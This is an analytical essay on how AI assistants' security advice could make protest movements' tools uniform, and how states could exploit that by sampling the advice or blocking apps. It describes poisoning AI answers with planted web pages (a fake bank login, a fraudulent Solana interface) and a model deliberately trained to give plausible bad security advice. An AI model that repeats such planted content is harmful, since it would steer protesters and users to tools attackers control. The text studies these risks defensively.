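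Daffalla and colleagues believe that the activists stayed safe partly because their defenses varied so much that the security services had no single defense to break. Among these studies, this is the closest to field evidence that varied defenses help a movement. But it is an interpretation of 13 interviews with people who came through the revolution, and activists whom the police caught out would have been harder to find and interview. The security services' weakness may also have helped. The activist who gave up the passcode said the intelligence service "wasn't that smart".

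### From one organizer to a whole movement

Suppose the nurse asks an AI assistant how to organize against the hospital closure, and it recommends Signal. At the first public meeting she puts a QR code for a Signal group on the wall. *Using Signal groups for activism* recommends this way of turning a meeting into a group, and it works because everyone who wants to know about the next meeting has to scan the code. Those who don't have Signal install it on the spot. The priest then starts a Signal group for his parish, because he and several parishioners who were at the meeting now have the app. The student does the same at the university. By the end of the month a few hundred people are using Signal, though only the nurse asked an AI for advice.

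Chatbots influence this movement much more than a survey would suggest, even though the survey would accurately show that almost no one in it takes security advice from them.

Organizers pass on security habits as well as apps, often deliberately. Activist Checklist was originally built so that organizers could send participants a checklist before a protest, and its *Digital Security for Direct Action Organizing* describes organizing an action as a chance to set norms. In Sudan, the moderator of a WhatsApp group sent a PDF of security measures to people who wanted to join and excluded anyone who didn't follow them.

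The effect of advice depends heavily on who receives it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a movement has 1,000 people in 40 groups of 25, and a group switches messaging apps only when more than half its members want to. If assistants persuade 100 members at random, almost certainly no group will switch. If they persuade 400, about six groups will. Six organizers who could each get their own group to switch would have the same effect. Real groups don't form at random and rarely take votes, but their members still have to switch together.

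A protester can turn off face unlock or subscribe to a VPN without coordinating with anyone, unlike switching messengers, so each person who takes the advice changes the movement's defenses a little. AI advice could therefore lead protesters to the same VPNs and settings through thousands of separate conversations, while it would influence their choice of messenger mainly through organizers.

Even organizers often have to use the app that people already have. One Hong Kong protester learned that activists abroad used Signal and tried to move the group to it, but the others were used to WhatsApp and stayed there. Another installed Telegram despite having heard that terrorists used it, because the groups were on it. In Sudan, an experienced activist who considered Signal safer used WhatsApp to reach people on the ground who didn't know how to use Signal. A second activist there didn't ask colleagues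 to switch to Telegram for its self-deleting messages, because they wouldn't have used that feature.

An organizer has the most freedom to choose a messenger when a group is new, and loses it as the group grows and settles on an app. AI advice about messengers should therefore matter most at the start of a movement and in countries where no single app dominates. In a country where nearly everyone uses WhatsApp, an assistant could recommend Signal for years and persuade only a few committees to switch.

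People also stay on platforms they distrust. Rosenbloom (2020) surveyed 50 Black Lives Matter activists for *Activists Want Better, Safer Technology*. Of these, 84% used social media to find information and 64% worried about privacy or surveillance there, so at least 24 of the 50 did both. The 14 queer Americans interviewed for *Like Lesbians Walking the Perimeter* sometimes rejected security advice because following it would have meant losing income or contact with other people. They preferred advice from support groups whose members faced similar threats.

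### Whether people do what a chatbot advises

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) tested how far people trust a chatbot on security by making it give bad advice. The researchers told 15 participants that they were trying out a new security assistant. Each participant had to set up a work laptop's password, firewall, antivirus software, encryption and screen lock, in varying order. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three steps. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice with plausible reasons, such as the claim that modern practice no longer required long passwords.

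Eight participants followed all of the bad advice, four followed some, and three followed none. They were most suspicious when the advice contradicted what they already knew, as when the chatbot told them to turn off the screen lock. They mostly accepted its suggestion to run several antivirus programs at once, which can sound sensible to someone who doesn't know the programs may interfere with each other.

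Protesters might be more careful than the participants, who were told to base their decisions on what the chatbot said and could not check its advice online. The laptop was a simulation, so mistakes did them no harm. Someone who might go to prison has a much better reason to check a second source. But the participants' doubts came from prior knowledge, and most people know more about screen locks than about which VPNs keep logs. A nurse who is new to protest would have little to compare the advice with.

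Good advice may also be easier to follow than bad advice, in which case the experiment understates how much people would follow a sound assistant's advice. The experiment can't show how many activists ask chatbots about security. That requires a survey of activists, which should count organizers and group administrators separately from everyone else because of how messengers spread. If 5% of members ask an AI but half of the administrators do, the figure for administrators matters more.

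### When the assistant is out of reach

In some of the countries where protesters need security advice most, the best-known assistants are not officially available. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed Russia, China or Iran among the countries it served. People there could still reach these assistants with a VPN and perhaps a foreign phone number, much as Sudanese iPhone owners got into Apple's store, but they needed a working VPN before they could ask these assistants for advice on choosing one.

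Others will ask a domestic model. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so a Chinese assistant is unlikely to explain frankly how to get around the censors. Researchers would need to test, in the local language, how domestic models in all three countries answer questions about VPNs. A refusal would do little harm beyond sending users elsewhere. But if a model recommended a VPN run by a company that cooperates with the police, its users would converge on a tool the state can already monitor, which is much worse than everyone using Signal.

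A movement that gets all its advice from one AI assistant has a single point of failure, even where the best assistants are available. The company can leave the country or suspend an account, and the government can block the service. An internet blackout also cuts off access just when people want to know how to manage without the internet. One Sudanese activist asked how anyone was supposed to download an offline messenger with no connection. A movement that had never saved its assistant's advice would likewise be unable to get it during a blackout.

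An assistant that stays online can also start giving bad advice. Lit and colleagues list several ways for an attacker to corrupt one, including planting false material in its training data or in the documents it searches. A corrupted assistant could mislead every organizer who consulted it that week, whereas a human trainer who is wrong or works for the police misleads the people at one workshop. The organizers would have trouble noticing, because if they compared the advice they had received, they would find that it matched.

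A movement can prepare a fallback cheaply. It can print a guide that a local trainer has checked, agree on a second way to communicate, and install any offline messenger while there is still a connection. It can also keep a small AI model on a laptop. Lit and colleagues ran two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 on their own equipment without internet access. A model like that would still work during a blackout, but it would have no information about which VPNs the government had blocked since it was trained.

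## What a state learns by asking the same questions

A police officer who wants to know how protesters protect themselves can ask an AI assistant the questions they would ask. He needs no warrant or technical training, and the organizers can't tell that he has done it. The answers help him predict what advice the protesters would get. This is useful to him only if he learns something he hadn't already learned from informants and seized phones, and if the protesters' defenses work less well once he knows about them. Neither condition seems to hold for most security advice, but there are exceptions.

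### Sampling the advice

An assistant's answers vary, so the officer would have to ask the same questions many times and count which advice recurs. He could write down questions a nurse or a bus driver might ask, put each one to several assistants, and record every app, setting and fallback in the answers. Auditing protest advice would involve nearly the same work, so researchers who published an audit would be doing most of that work for him.

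Sampling answers from AI models is cheap. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected about 200,000 answers to programming questions from five models, and estimates that a project of that size costs about $1,160. At the same price per answer, an audit with 32,500 answers would cost about $190.

The officer would need very few answers to find the most common advice. An app that appears in 90% of the answers will almost certainly turn up in at least one of the first two. Rarer suggestions require more answers. If a fallback appears in 5% of the answers, a sample of 50 would miss it about 8% of the time.

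Rarer suggestions also seem to depend more on who is asking, as Jack and colleagues found with shopping advice. If that is also true of advice about messengers, the officer can predict an assistant's first suggestion well, but he probably knows that one already. He will predict the third or fourth poorly, because he doesn't know what each protester told the assistant about herself.

### What the police already know

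By the time a movement is large enough to worry a government, the police usually have better evidence of its habits than an AI can give them. Download charts show which messengers are spreading, and internet providers can see which customers connect to a VPN. Protesters in Hong Kong assumed that officers were reading their large Telegram groups. Police can also check a seized phone to see which apps its owner installed, whereas an assistant's answers only show what advice she may have received.

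How much the officer gains by asking an assistant depends on what he wants to know:

| What the police want to know | Where they can already look | What an assistant probably adds |
|---|---|---|
| The main messenger | Download charts, informants, seized phones | Almost nothing |
| Phone settings | Published guides, seized phones | Little |
| Which VPNs people use | Network traffic, published rankings | Names of VPNs that may soon become popular |
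| Where people will go after a block | Earlier blocks, downloads once the block has begun | A forecast before the block |
| Cover stories and meeting habits | Informants, interrogations | Possibly a lot, if people get them from an assistant |

The main advantage of sampling is that the state can act sooner. Suppose the government plans to block Signal, and 80% of the assistants' answers name the same replacement. The government could block both apps on the same morning, before anyone has used Signal to agree on the replacement. Without the forecast, it would have to wait to see what people download, which might give the movement several days.

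But the forecast only covers groups that take the assistant's advice. If one group in ten does, the government can use the forecast to predict what 8 groups in 100 will do. The other 90 will probably move to whichever app most of their members already have, and the police can find that out without an AI. The assistant may well recommend the same app, in which case the forecast is right but the police learn nothing new from it.

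Sampling an AI assistant's answers probably helps a poorly trained police force more than a sophisticated one. An officer who asked how activists prepare for a phone search might learn within a minute about tricks like the decoy accounts used in Sudan.

### When secrecy matters

Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows their methods. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies had to protect, and an enemy could capture a codebook on the battlefield. Kerckhoffs's second rule was that a system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, and the users must be able to change it at will.

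This rule is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, and some organizations have taken it literally. A former official at the US National Security Agency's computer security center told the computer scientist Steven Bellovin that the center's standard assumption was that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

The reason for the principle is practical. Users can replace a leaked key in moments, but if security depends on a secret design and the design leaks, someone has to invent a new system and get it to everyone who used the old one.

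Signal's encryption passes Kerckhoffs's test easily. An officer who learns that the whole movement uses Signal still doesn't have the keys, which are on the members' phones. A long passcode passes too, since the officer knows only that it is long. Disappearing messages do slightly worse. They still disappear, but an officer who knows that nearly everyone sets the timer to a week knows how quickly he has to seize a phone.

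Other defenses, such as the remote wiping that Hong Kong's group administrators tried after arrests, work only while the police don't know about them. A cover story stops working when twelve people arrested on the same evening all tell it. If assistants advise every committee to meet in a public library on a weekday afternoon, the police know where and when to find them. An unlisted server gets users past a block only until the censor learns its address.

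In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire contrasts the cryptographers' rule with the older military rule that loose lips sink ships, and asks how disclosure can both improve and harm security. According to *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a Shostack + Friends blog post about the paper, his model includes a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attack.

An officer who wants to learn a protest movement's cover stories by questioning people has to detain them one at a time, and the movement soon notices. If the stories come from an AI assistant, he can ask it the same questions and collect 50 of them in an afternoon without alerting anyone. Standard advice can therefore ruin a defense that would have lasted for months if each group had made up its own stories.

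A movement can also address this by following Kerckhoffs's principle, letting the police know the method but keeping something small and easily changed secret. Suppose the standard advice is to list 20 possible meeting places and draw one by lot each week. An officer who has read the advice, and even the list, still has only a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right place. The committee has to actually draw lots, though, because an AI asked to pick a place at random may choose some places more often than others.

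### Passwords that repeat

The clearest measurements of such favorites come from passwords. In *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026), the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The model gave only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. The passwords looked strong, with 14 to 16 letters, digits and symbols in no obvious order, and a popular password program rated one of them excellent.

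The program was wrong because it examined the password and not the process that produced it. Engineers measure how unpredictable such a process is by its entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely results. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible result. Four equally likely results give 2 bits. If one comes up 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits, because anyone who always guesses the common result will nearly always be right.

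Irregular assumed a set of 70 characters. If all were equally likely, each character in a password would contribute 6.13 bits, and a 16-character password would have about 98 bits. But more than half of Claude's passwords began with a capital G, so the first character contributed only 2.08 bits. The estimated total for all 16 positions was about 27 bits. For a 20-character password from GPT-5.2, the researchers instead used the probabilities the model gave for each character and estimated about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random password of that length. Twenty bits is about a million possibilities, which a computer can sometimes try within seconds.

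Even 27 bits may overstate the safety of Claude's passwords. Entropy is an average over all the passwords, but an attacker starts with the most likely one, which would have been right 36% of the time in this sample. A phone's ten-attempt limit, which would stop an attacker who needs a million guesses, doesn't help when the first guess is right.

Making the model more random didn't fix the problem. The most common answer came up all ten times at Claude's lowest randomness setting and still came up twice in ten tries at the highest.

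GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords in public code, repeated the test on 40 models, collecting 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique. The GPT-5 family never repeated a password, but half of GPT-5.2's passwords contained the same pair of characters. AI shopping advice is similarly repetitive.

GitGuardian then looked for AI-made passwords in real use. It trained simple statistical models, which predict each character from the one before, to recognize them, and ran the models on 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, between November 2025 and March 2026. About 28,000, or roughly 1 in 1,200, looked AI-made. The test was deliberately cautious, so the true number may be higher, but the company concluded that the problem is not widespread. Someone who could predict every AI-made password could still guess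 very few of the passwords in the collection. Likewise, a police force could predict an assistant's advice perfectly and learn little about a movement whose members rarely ask for it.

The two companies also got different results from what was nominally the same model. More than half of Irregular's passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 began with a capital letter, whereas GitGuardian reports that Claude Opus always began with a lowercase one. They presumably sampled it differently. Irregular used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, without the standing instructions that Claude's own apps add, and notes that this may have affected its results. Wording can matter too. When Irregular asked some coding assistants to "suggest" a password instead of "generate" one, the assistants made one up instead of using a secure random generator. An officer who doesn't query a model the way protesters do could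 easily get very consistent answers that no protester receives.

Predictability is a smaller problem for apps than for passwords, which are useful only if they are hard to guess. An app is useful partly because other people have it, and guessing that the nurse uses Signal doesn't open her messages. The password findings are more relevant when protesters ask an assistant to invent something secret, such as a code word or a cover story. If the model's answers repeat there too, several committees could end up with the same code word, and the police could find it by asking the model. Researchers could test this the way Irregular tested passwords.

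### Mistakes that attackers can prepare for

Sampling can also show an attacker which mistakes a model tends to make. If an assistant often gives a web address that doesn't exist, for example, the attacker can register it and wait for visitors.

In 2025 the anti-phishing company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, in ordinary language, where to log in to 50 brands' websites. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the answers contained 97 web domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. These figures don't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own, because Netcraft counted each domain once, however often it came up. Newer models may also do better, especially if they search the web.

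The models did worse on small banks and credit unions than on global companies, which is the more useful finding for protesters. An assistant will probably give the correct web address for Signal, but it might give a made-up one for a local bail fund.

Programmers have a similar problem with packages, which are ready-made software installed by name from a public registry. A volunteer who builds a website for the movement might ask an assistant for the code and install whatever packages it names. Churilov repeated an experiment that Spracklen and colleagues had run on older models, this time with five newer ones, and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, depending on the model. All five models invented the same 104 names among others, so an attacker who managed to register one of these names could reach users of any of the five.

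Many invented package names also recur when the same question is repeated. When Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. An attacker would have to repeat the questions to tell which names are worth registering. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

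Even so, few people seem to register these names. Churilov tracked 2,282 of them, and about six months later 25 had been registered, at least one with malware. A list of the names that all five models shared had been public by accident for most of that time, but its names were no more likely to be registered than comparable names that had stayed private. The comparison was small and could only have detected a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. The result is still mildly reassuring for researchers who worry that auditing protest advice would help the police more than the protesters.

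Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 study from the security company Palo Alto Networks, went further and used models to predict which domains criminals would register. The researchers asked two models 685,339 questions about 913 brands and collected about 250,000 unregistered domains from the answers. They prioritized domains that both models produced and that came up even at the least random setting. They then watched for registrations, and criminals registered some of the domains 18 to 51 days after the models first produced them. One domain imitated a national postal service's online marketplace, and an attacker registered it 23 days after the prediction, intending to steal customers' payment details.

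The correct predictions don't show that the criminals had asked a model. A scammer imitating a bank can think of adding "business" to its name without help, and criminals had registered one such domain 11 months before the models produced it. With 250,000 domains on the list, some matches were also likely by chance. Police who use an assistant to predict a movement's choices face the same problem, because its predictions are most accurate when the choices are obvious enough for the police to guess without it.

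### Planted pages

A state could also try to change the advice. Assistants that search the web can repeat what they find there, including text written to mislead them. In one case Netcraft describes, the AI search engine Perplexity was asked for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo and put a fake page above the real one.

In another case, a criminal created a fake programming interface for the cryptocurrency network Solana, which sent users' payments to the criminal's account. Tutorials, forum posts and dozens of code repositories promoted the interface. Netcraft believes the aim was to get AI coding assistants to recommend it, and found at least five people who had copied the code into their projects. Some of the projects showed signs of AI tool use, but this doesn't prove that an AI recommended the code, since the victims could have found a tutorial themselves.

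A government could do something similar by publishing helpful-looking guides that recommend a VPN it controls. This would probably be hardest in English, where EFF and many others have published good guides, and easiest in a language with few of them, where a handful of planted pages could be most of what an assistant finds. Sampling would be more useful here than it is for prediction, because the government could keep asking the assistants about VPNs to see whether they had started to recommend its own.

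None of this research documents a government that has sampled assistants to predict protesters' defenses or planted pages to mislead them. The attackers in Netcraft's and Unit 42's cases seem to have been after money or login details, and Churilov doesn't guess at the motives of the people who registered invented names. But the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that governments aren't doing it, because sampling leaves almost no public trace. The AI company might notice thousands of automated questions, but it would have trouble distinguishing an officer who asks a few dozen from a worried protester.

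## Measuring the risk of relying on one tool

If everyone in a movement uses the same messenger, any member can reach any other, but a government can cut them all off with one block. A block does less harm if members use many messengers, but then many of them can't reach each other even without a block. Simple arithmetic shows how closely the benefit and the risk are linked, and how a movement can weaken that link.

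### Contact and exposure

In a hypothetical movement of 1,000 people who each use exactly one messenger, 800 use Signal, 150 use WhatsApp and 50 use Telegram. If two members meet at random, the chance that both use Signal is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance is 2.25% for WhatsApp and 0.25% for Telegram. The chance that they can message each other is the sum of these, 66.5%.

This total is called the concentration index. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. The formula is H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², where each s is the share of members who use one of the tools. (Entropy, which measures a password's unpredictability, is also written H but is a different quantity.) Here H is 0.665. If the 1,000 people were split evenly among five messengers, H would be 5 × 0.2², or 0.20.

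The index also measures exposure, meaning the average share of the movement that would lose service if a randomly chosen member's messenger stopped working for everyone. There is an 80% chance that this messenger is Signal, in which case 80% of members lose service, a 15% chance that 15% do, and a 5% chance that 5% do. The average loss is again 66.5%. Anything that makes two random members more likely to share a tool therefore increases the average loss by the same amount.

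But a government doesn't pick a random member and block whatever she uses. It will probably block the most popular tool:

| | Shares of 80%, 15% and 5% | Five equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who share a tool before the block | 66.5% | 20% |
| Members cut off by the block | 80% | 20% |
| Pairs who share a working tool afterwards | 2.5% | 16% |

The scattered movement loses much less contact, mainly because fewer of its pairs were in contact to begin with. The concentrated movement has more pairs in contact on average unless the government blocks the largest tool more than 77.5% of the time. But that average could mislead an organizer, because the government chooses when to block the tool, and one block on the night before a march may matter more than a year of good contact.

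These figures assume that the block works completely, that nobody gets around it or switches tools, and that every pair of members is equally important. Geer and colleagues use a similar assumption, Metcalfe's law, which states that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. Under that law, a movement that splits among separate tools keeps a fraction H of its value, or 20% if it splits into five equal groups. Geer and colleagues concede that such laws are probably not precise.

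For protesters, the assumption overstates the harm of splitting across messengers. The bus driver needs to reach the other drivers at his depot much more than a random student. If the five groups are organizations that each chose their own messenger, H is still 0.20, but everyone can reach their own colleagues. A few people with two apps can pass messages between the organizations.

### Fallbacks

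Most people have more than one messenger on their phones, which changes the results considerably. Suppose everyone in the movement uses tool A and has installed tool B as an agreed fallback. Blocking A then only forces them to switch to B, but blocking both ends all contact.

If each person chooses a fallback alone, and the choices split evenly among four tools, the movement does much worse after the first block. Two random members then share a fallback only 4 × (1/4)², or 25%, of the time. If the government also blocks one of the four fallbacks, this falls to 3 × (1/4)², or 18.75%. The movement is hard to silence completely, but most pairs of members don't share a working tool even before this second block.

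People can avoid much of this loss by each installing two fallbacks. The last row of the table assumes that everyone has two of the same four tools and that all six pairs are equally common.

| Fallbacks | Pairs in contact after A is blocked | After one fallback is blocked too | After two are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each person has one of four | 25% | 18.75% | 12.5% |
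| Each person has two of four | 83.3% | 66.7% | 47.2% |

The second fallback helps so much because two people need only one app in common. But they have to check the right one, and they must have installed it before the block. The table also assumes the government blocks apps one at a time. If it cuts off the internet, every app that needs a connection fails at once.

An assistant that recommends the same fallback to everyone would give the movement the arrangement in the first row. That arrangement is the best of the three as long as B keeps working, but the worst if the police have also asked the assistant and block both apps on the same morning.

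Members of a group can also choose a fallback together, so that they stay in touch with each other after A is blocked, whatever other groups have chosen. If the groups' choices split evenly among four tools, the 25% figure applies only to contact between members of different groups.

### Secrets on one tool or five

One leak is enough to ruin a secret, so secrecy requires a different calculation. Suppose that each of five messaging apps has a 5% chance of being compromised in the next year, independently of the others, and that a compromise exposes every conversation on that app.

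If each of five messengers has an independent 5% chance of failing, a committee that keeps its conversation on one of them has a 5% chance of exposure. If its members can't agree on an app and someone copies every message to all five, the chance that at least one fails and leaks the conversation is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Schneier (2010) makes the same point about computer networks in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. A network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so diversity can make it less secure by giving attackers more kinds of component to choose from.

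Now suppose that five committees have separate secrets, and compare what happens if they all use one messenger with what happens if each has its own:

| | All on one messenger | Each on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of committees exposed | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one is exposed | 5% | 22.6% |
| Chance that all five are exposed | 5% | About 1 in 3.2 million |

The average exposure is the same, but using separate messengers makes it less likely that every committee is exposed and more likely that at least one is. Whether that is better depends on what each committee knows about the others. If the nurse's committee has the whole movement's membership list, a leak there is nearly as bad as a leak everywhere, and all five should use the safest messenger they can find. If each committee knows only its own plans, using separate messengers limits the damage.

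The comparison also assumes that the five messengers are equally good. If the best one has a 1% risk and the other four have a 5% risk each, the average risk per committee is 4.2% when each committee uses a different messenger and 1% when they all use the best one.

The least realistic assumption is that failures are independent. Messengers run on the same few phone operating systems, and some share encryption code. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in a shared part exposes all five messengers, and that the rest of each one's 5% risk comes from its own faults. The chance that all five committees are exposed rises from 1 in 3.2 million to about 1 in 100. The risk to a conversation copied to all five falls slightly, to 19.4%, because the failures overlap. Separation still helps, but much less than it would if failures were independent.

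Getting advice from several AI models raises the same problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that several models all get the same case wrong. If each of five models has a 5% chance of error and has learned from separate data, all five will fail together about once in 3.2 million cases. Models that learn from the same data can fail together much more often.

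Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by data that lack the relevant cases. Training a model again on the same data can help with the first kind, but only more data will help much with the second. For example, if 1 document in 1,000 is about protest in a particular country, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance. A protester in that country could ask five models trained on the smaller sample and get the same wrong answer from each.

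### The argument over Windows

Computer scientists argued at length about similar trade-offs after Geer and colleagues criticized Microsoft's dominance in a 2003 report. The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. A similar cap on messengers would keep H at or below 0.5. If two apps each had half the members, blocking one would cut off half of the movement and leave 25% of pairs in contact.

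But the report also recommended that governments require interoperability, meaning that different systems can work together through common standards. An office that uses both Windows computers and Macs loses little contact, because their users can still email each other. Signal users can't message WhatsApp users, so the cap would reduce contact within a movement by up to half.

In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a published exchange about the report, Geer divides serious computer risks into two types. One is an attack on something unique and essential, such as an airport's radar, which its operators can protect by spending money on layers of defense and spare copies. The other is a cascade, in which each infected computer attacks the next, and Geer thinks only diversity works against it. A messenger's central servers are more like the radar than like a million infected computers,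 so Geer's argument for diversity applies to them less directly, although spare copies of the servers don't help against a block.

Aucsmith replies that diversity costs money. He points out that airlines standardize their fleets because it makes aircraft cheaper to buy, operate and maintain, even though a design fault could ground every aircraft of one type. For a movement, diversity also makes training harder. A volunteer trainer with one free evening can probably teach the priest's parishioners to use one messenger well, but not three.

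In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, an analyst named Gartenberg doubts that diversity would deter attackers. He argues that any popular operating system attracts them, and that the alternatives would too if they grew. This is a fair objection to the idea that a less popular messenger is safer in itself. It is less convincing as a defense of everyone using the same one, because an attacker who has to break five systems to reach everyone has more work to do.

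Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later found three flaws in its argument. The first is that computers with the same software still differ in their other defenses. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because many computers had up-to-date antivirus software or were on locked-down networks. Similarly, a flaw in Signal might not affect members of a movement who had already installed an update, although a block on Signal would affect every member.

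The second flaw is that the report underestimated the drawbacks of diversity. Schneier thinks one system secured by experts is much safer than two set up by less skilled people. The third is that a little diversity doesn't achieve much. Hundreds of varieties protect South America's potatoes, but he considers two operating systems little better than one. This is too pessimistic about blocking, since even one good fallback can keep a movement's members in touch when their main tool is blocked. His case is stronger for secrecy, because a second messenger gives attackers another way in. Schneier still considers monoculture dangerous, but thinks protecting the systems people already have is more important.

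The US Air Force had to settle the question in practice, because it planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop that the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not Bruce Schneier) held for it in 2007. They divide attacks into three types:

- **Configuration attacks** exploit bad settings. Standardization helps here, because experts can work out one safe setup for everyone.
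- **Technology attacks** exploit flaws in the software. Standardization makes these worse, because every computer has the same flaws.
- **Trust attacks** exploit computers' trust in each other. Diversity can make these worse, because an attacker needs to break into only one computer to reach the rest.

All three types have counterparts in a protest movement. A member who leaves face unlock on has a configuration problem, a flaw in Signal is a technology problem, and an informer in the group chat is a trust problem. Standard advice from an assistant could help with the first and make the second more damaging, while doing little about the third. Which matters most depends on how the police operate. The workshop also had difficulty judging this, because it had no data on how common each type of attack was.

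It recommended that the Air Force go ahead, since bad settings were probably the easiest target, but add artificial diversity to the software. This means automatically rearranging each copy's internal layout, so that an attack written for one copy usually crashes another instead of taking it over. Microsoft had already announced something similar for Windows Vista in 2006. The announcement gave Geer, who had lost his job after the 2003 report, a sense of "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argues that the usual view of monoculture oversimplifies, but also favors combining a shared system with automated diversity.

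The workshop also warned that no one had a measure of diversity that could predict how well systems would resist each type of attack. The concentration index has the same limitation. It counts five apps that share encryption code as five different tools, which is reasonable for predicting the effect of a block but misleading for predicting the effect of a flaw in that code.

### What carries over from hiring

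The more recent debate is about algorithms that make or guide decisions, especially in hiring. This is closer to AI advice than Windows is.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that two firms can both lose by sharing a more accurate hiring algorithm. They compare this result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower. Their proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own judgment. But a firm using its own judgment would do better if its rival did the same, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Both firms would therefore gain by giving up the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate, neither firm wants to give it up alone, but both would still be better off without it.

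The loss is small in their examples, about 4% in one case with two firms and three candidates. In another case, with three firms, each firm's average result is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

The loss can be larger, but under some assumptions it has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that if firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable total. The result assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can be systematically wrong, the loss has no limit, which matters for protesters if assistants share outdated advice about VPNs.

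Protesters can all use Signal without competing for it, but some other resources are limited. If assistants send all five committees to the same volunteer lawyer, the last to call may wait for days, whereas they might have found five different lawyers with separate recommendations. Unlisted servers that get users past a block could pose a similar problem if heavy use of one makes the censors notice it.

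Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that the usual objections to shared algorithms are weaker than critics have claimed. (Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 paper.) One objection is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. They reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. This is persuasive for hiring but not for protest tools, because nothing limits how many protesters one failure can harm. Hedden and Raghavan recognize that such cases differ. For example, every film award could go to the same actor, so a shared ranking could exclude more people there.

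They also argue that a firm has a reason not to rely only on the shared algorithm, since it may find good candidates its rivals missed by looking elsewhere. Messenger users have the opposite incentive, because they need the app that others already have. Geer and colleagues described the same pressure in offices: "If everyone else can only use Office then so must you."

Another objection is that separate algorithms together hold more information than one. Hedden and Raghavan agree, but point out that a single algorithm could combine that information. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. Firms that shared the average of many independent estimates made the best hires, closely followed by firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that shared a single estimate did worst. An AI assistant that combined the knowledge of many security trainers might likewise give better advice than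 any one of them. But it would still give everyone the same advice, so the movement's tools could become more concentrated even as the advice improved.

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that people who share information stop exploring. They model this with two slot machines whose payouts are unknown. Each player chooses the machine that has paid better so far. If the better machine happens to pay badly early on, and everyone sees the same record, they may all stop playing it permanently. If several groups keep separate records, some will probably keep playing it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the information needed to identify the better machine.

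Sharing information harms exploration less in hiring, because firms can't all hire the same person and some have to try lower-ranked candidates. Protesters can all use the same messenger, so none of them has to try a lower-ranked one. If an early version of an app worked badly and every assistant began advising against it, a movement might never find out that the app had improved. Hedden and Raghavan note that a few people who ignore the recommendations can be enough to prevent this. With messengers, it would take small groups, such as the student and a few friends, because one person can't test a messenger alone.

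## How states block messaging apps: Telegram and Signal

Blocking a messaging app does not cut off every user at once, as simple estimates of its effect assume. Russia has tried twice to block Telegram, and Iran banned it in 2018, yet millions of people in both countries kept using it. Signal is much less popular, and governments seem to block it more easily.

Nobody has shown that AI advice led to any of these campaigns, and the earliest began before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

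### Where a messenger can be cut

The nurse's phone depends on several companies to receive messages about the hospital, and a government can pressure each of them.

States can make a messaging app harder to get. In 2022 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge suspended Telegram for ignoring court orders and, as 9to5Mac reported, told Apple and Google to help keep Brazilians off it. India banned Telegram for six days in June 2026 because swindlers were using it to sell fake medical entrance exam papers. When the ban ended, the app returned to Google Play, according to Vedomosti's *В Ираке заблокировали доступ к Telegram* (2026). People who already have an app can usually keep it after a store removes it, but they may stop getting updates, including any that help it get around a block.

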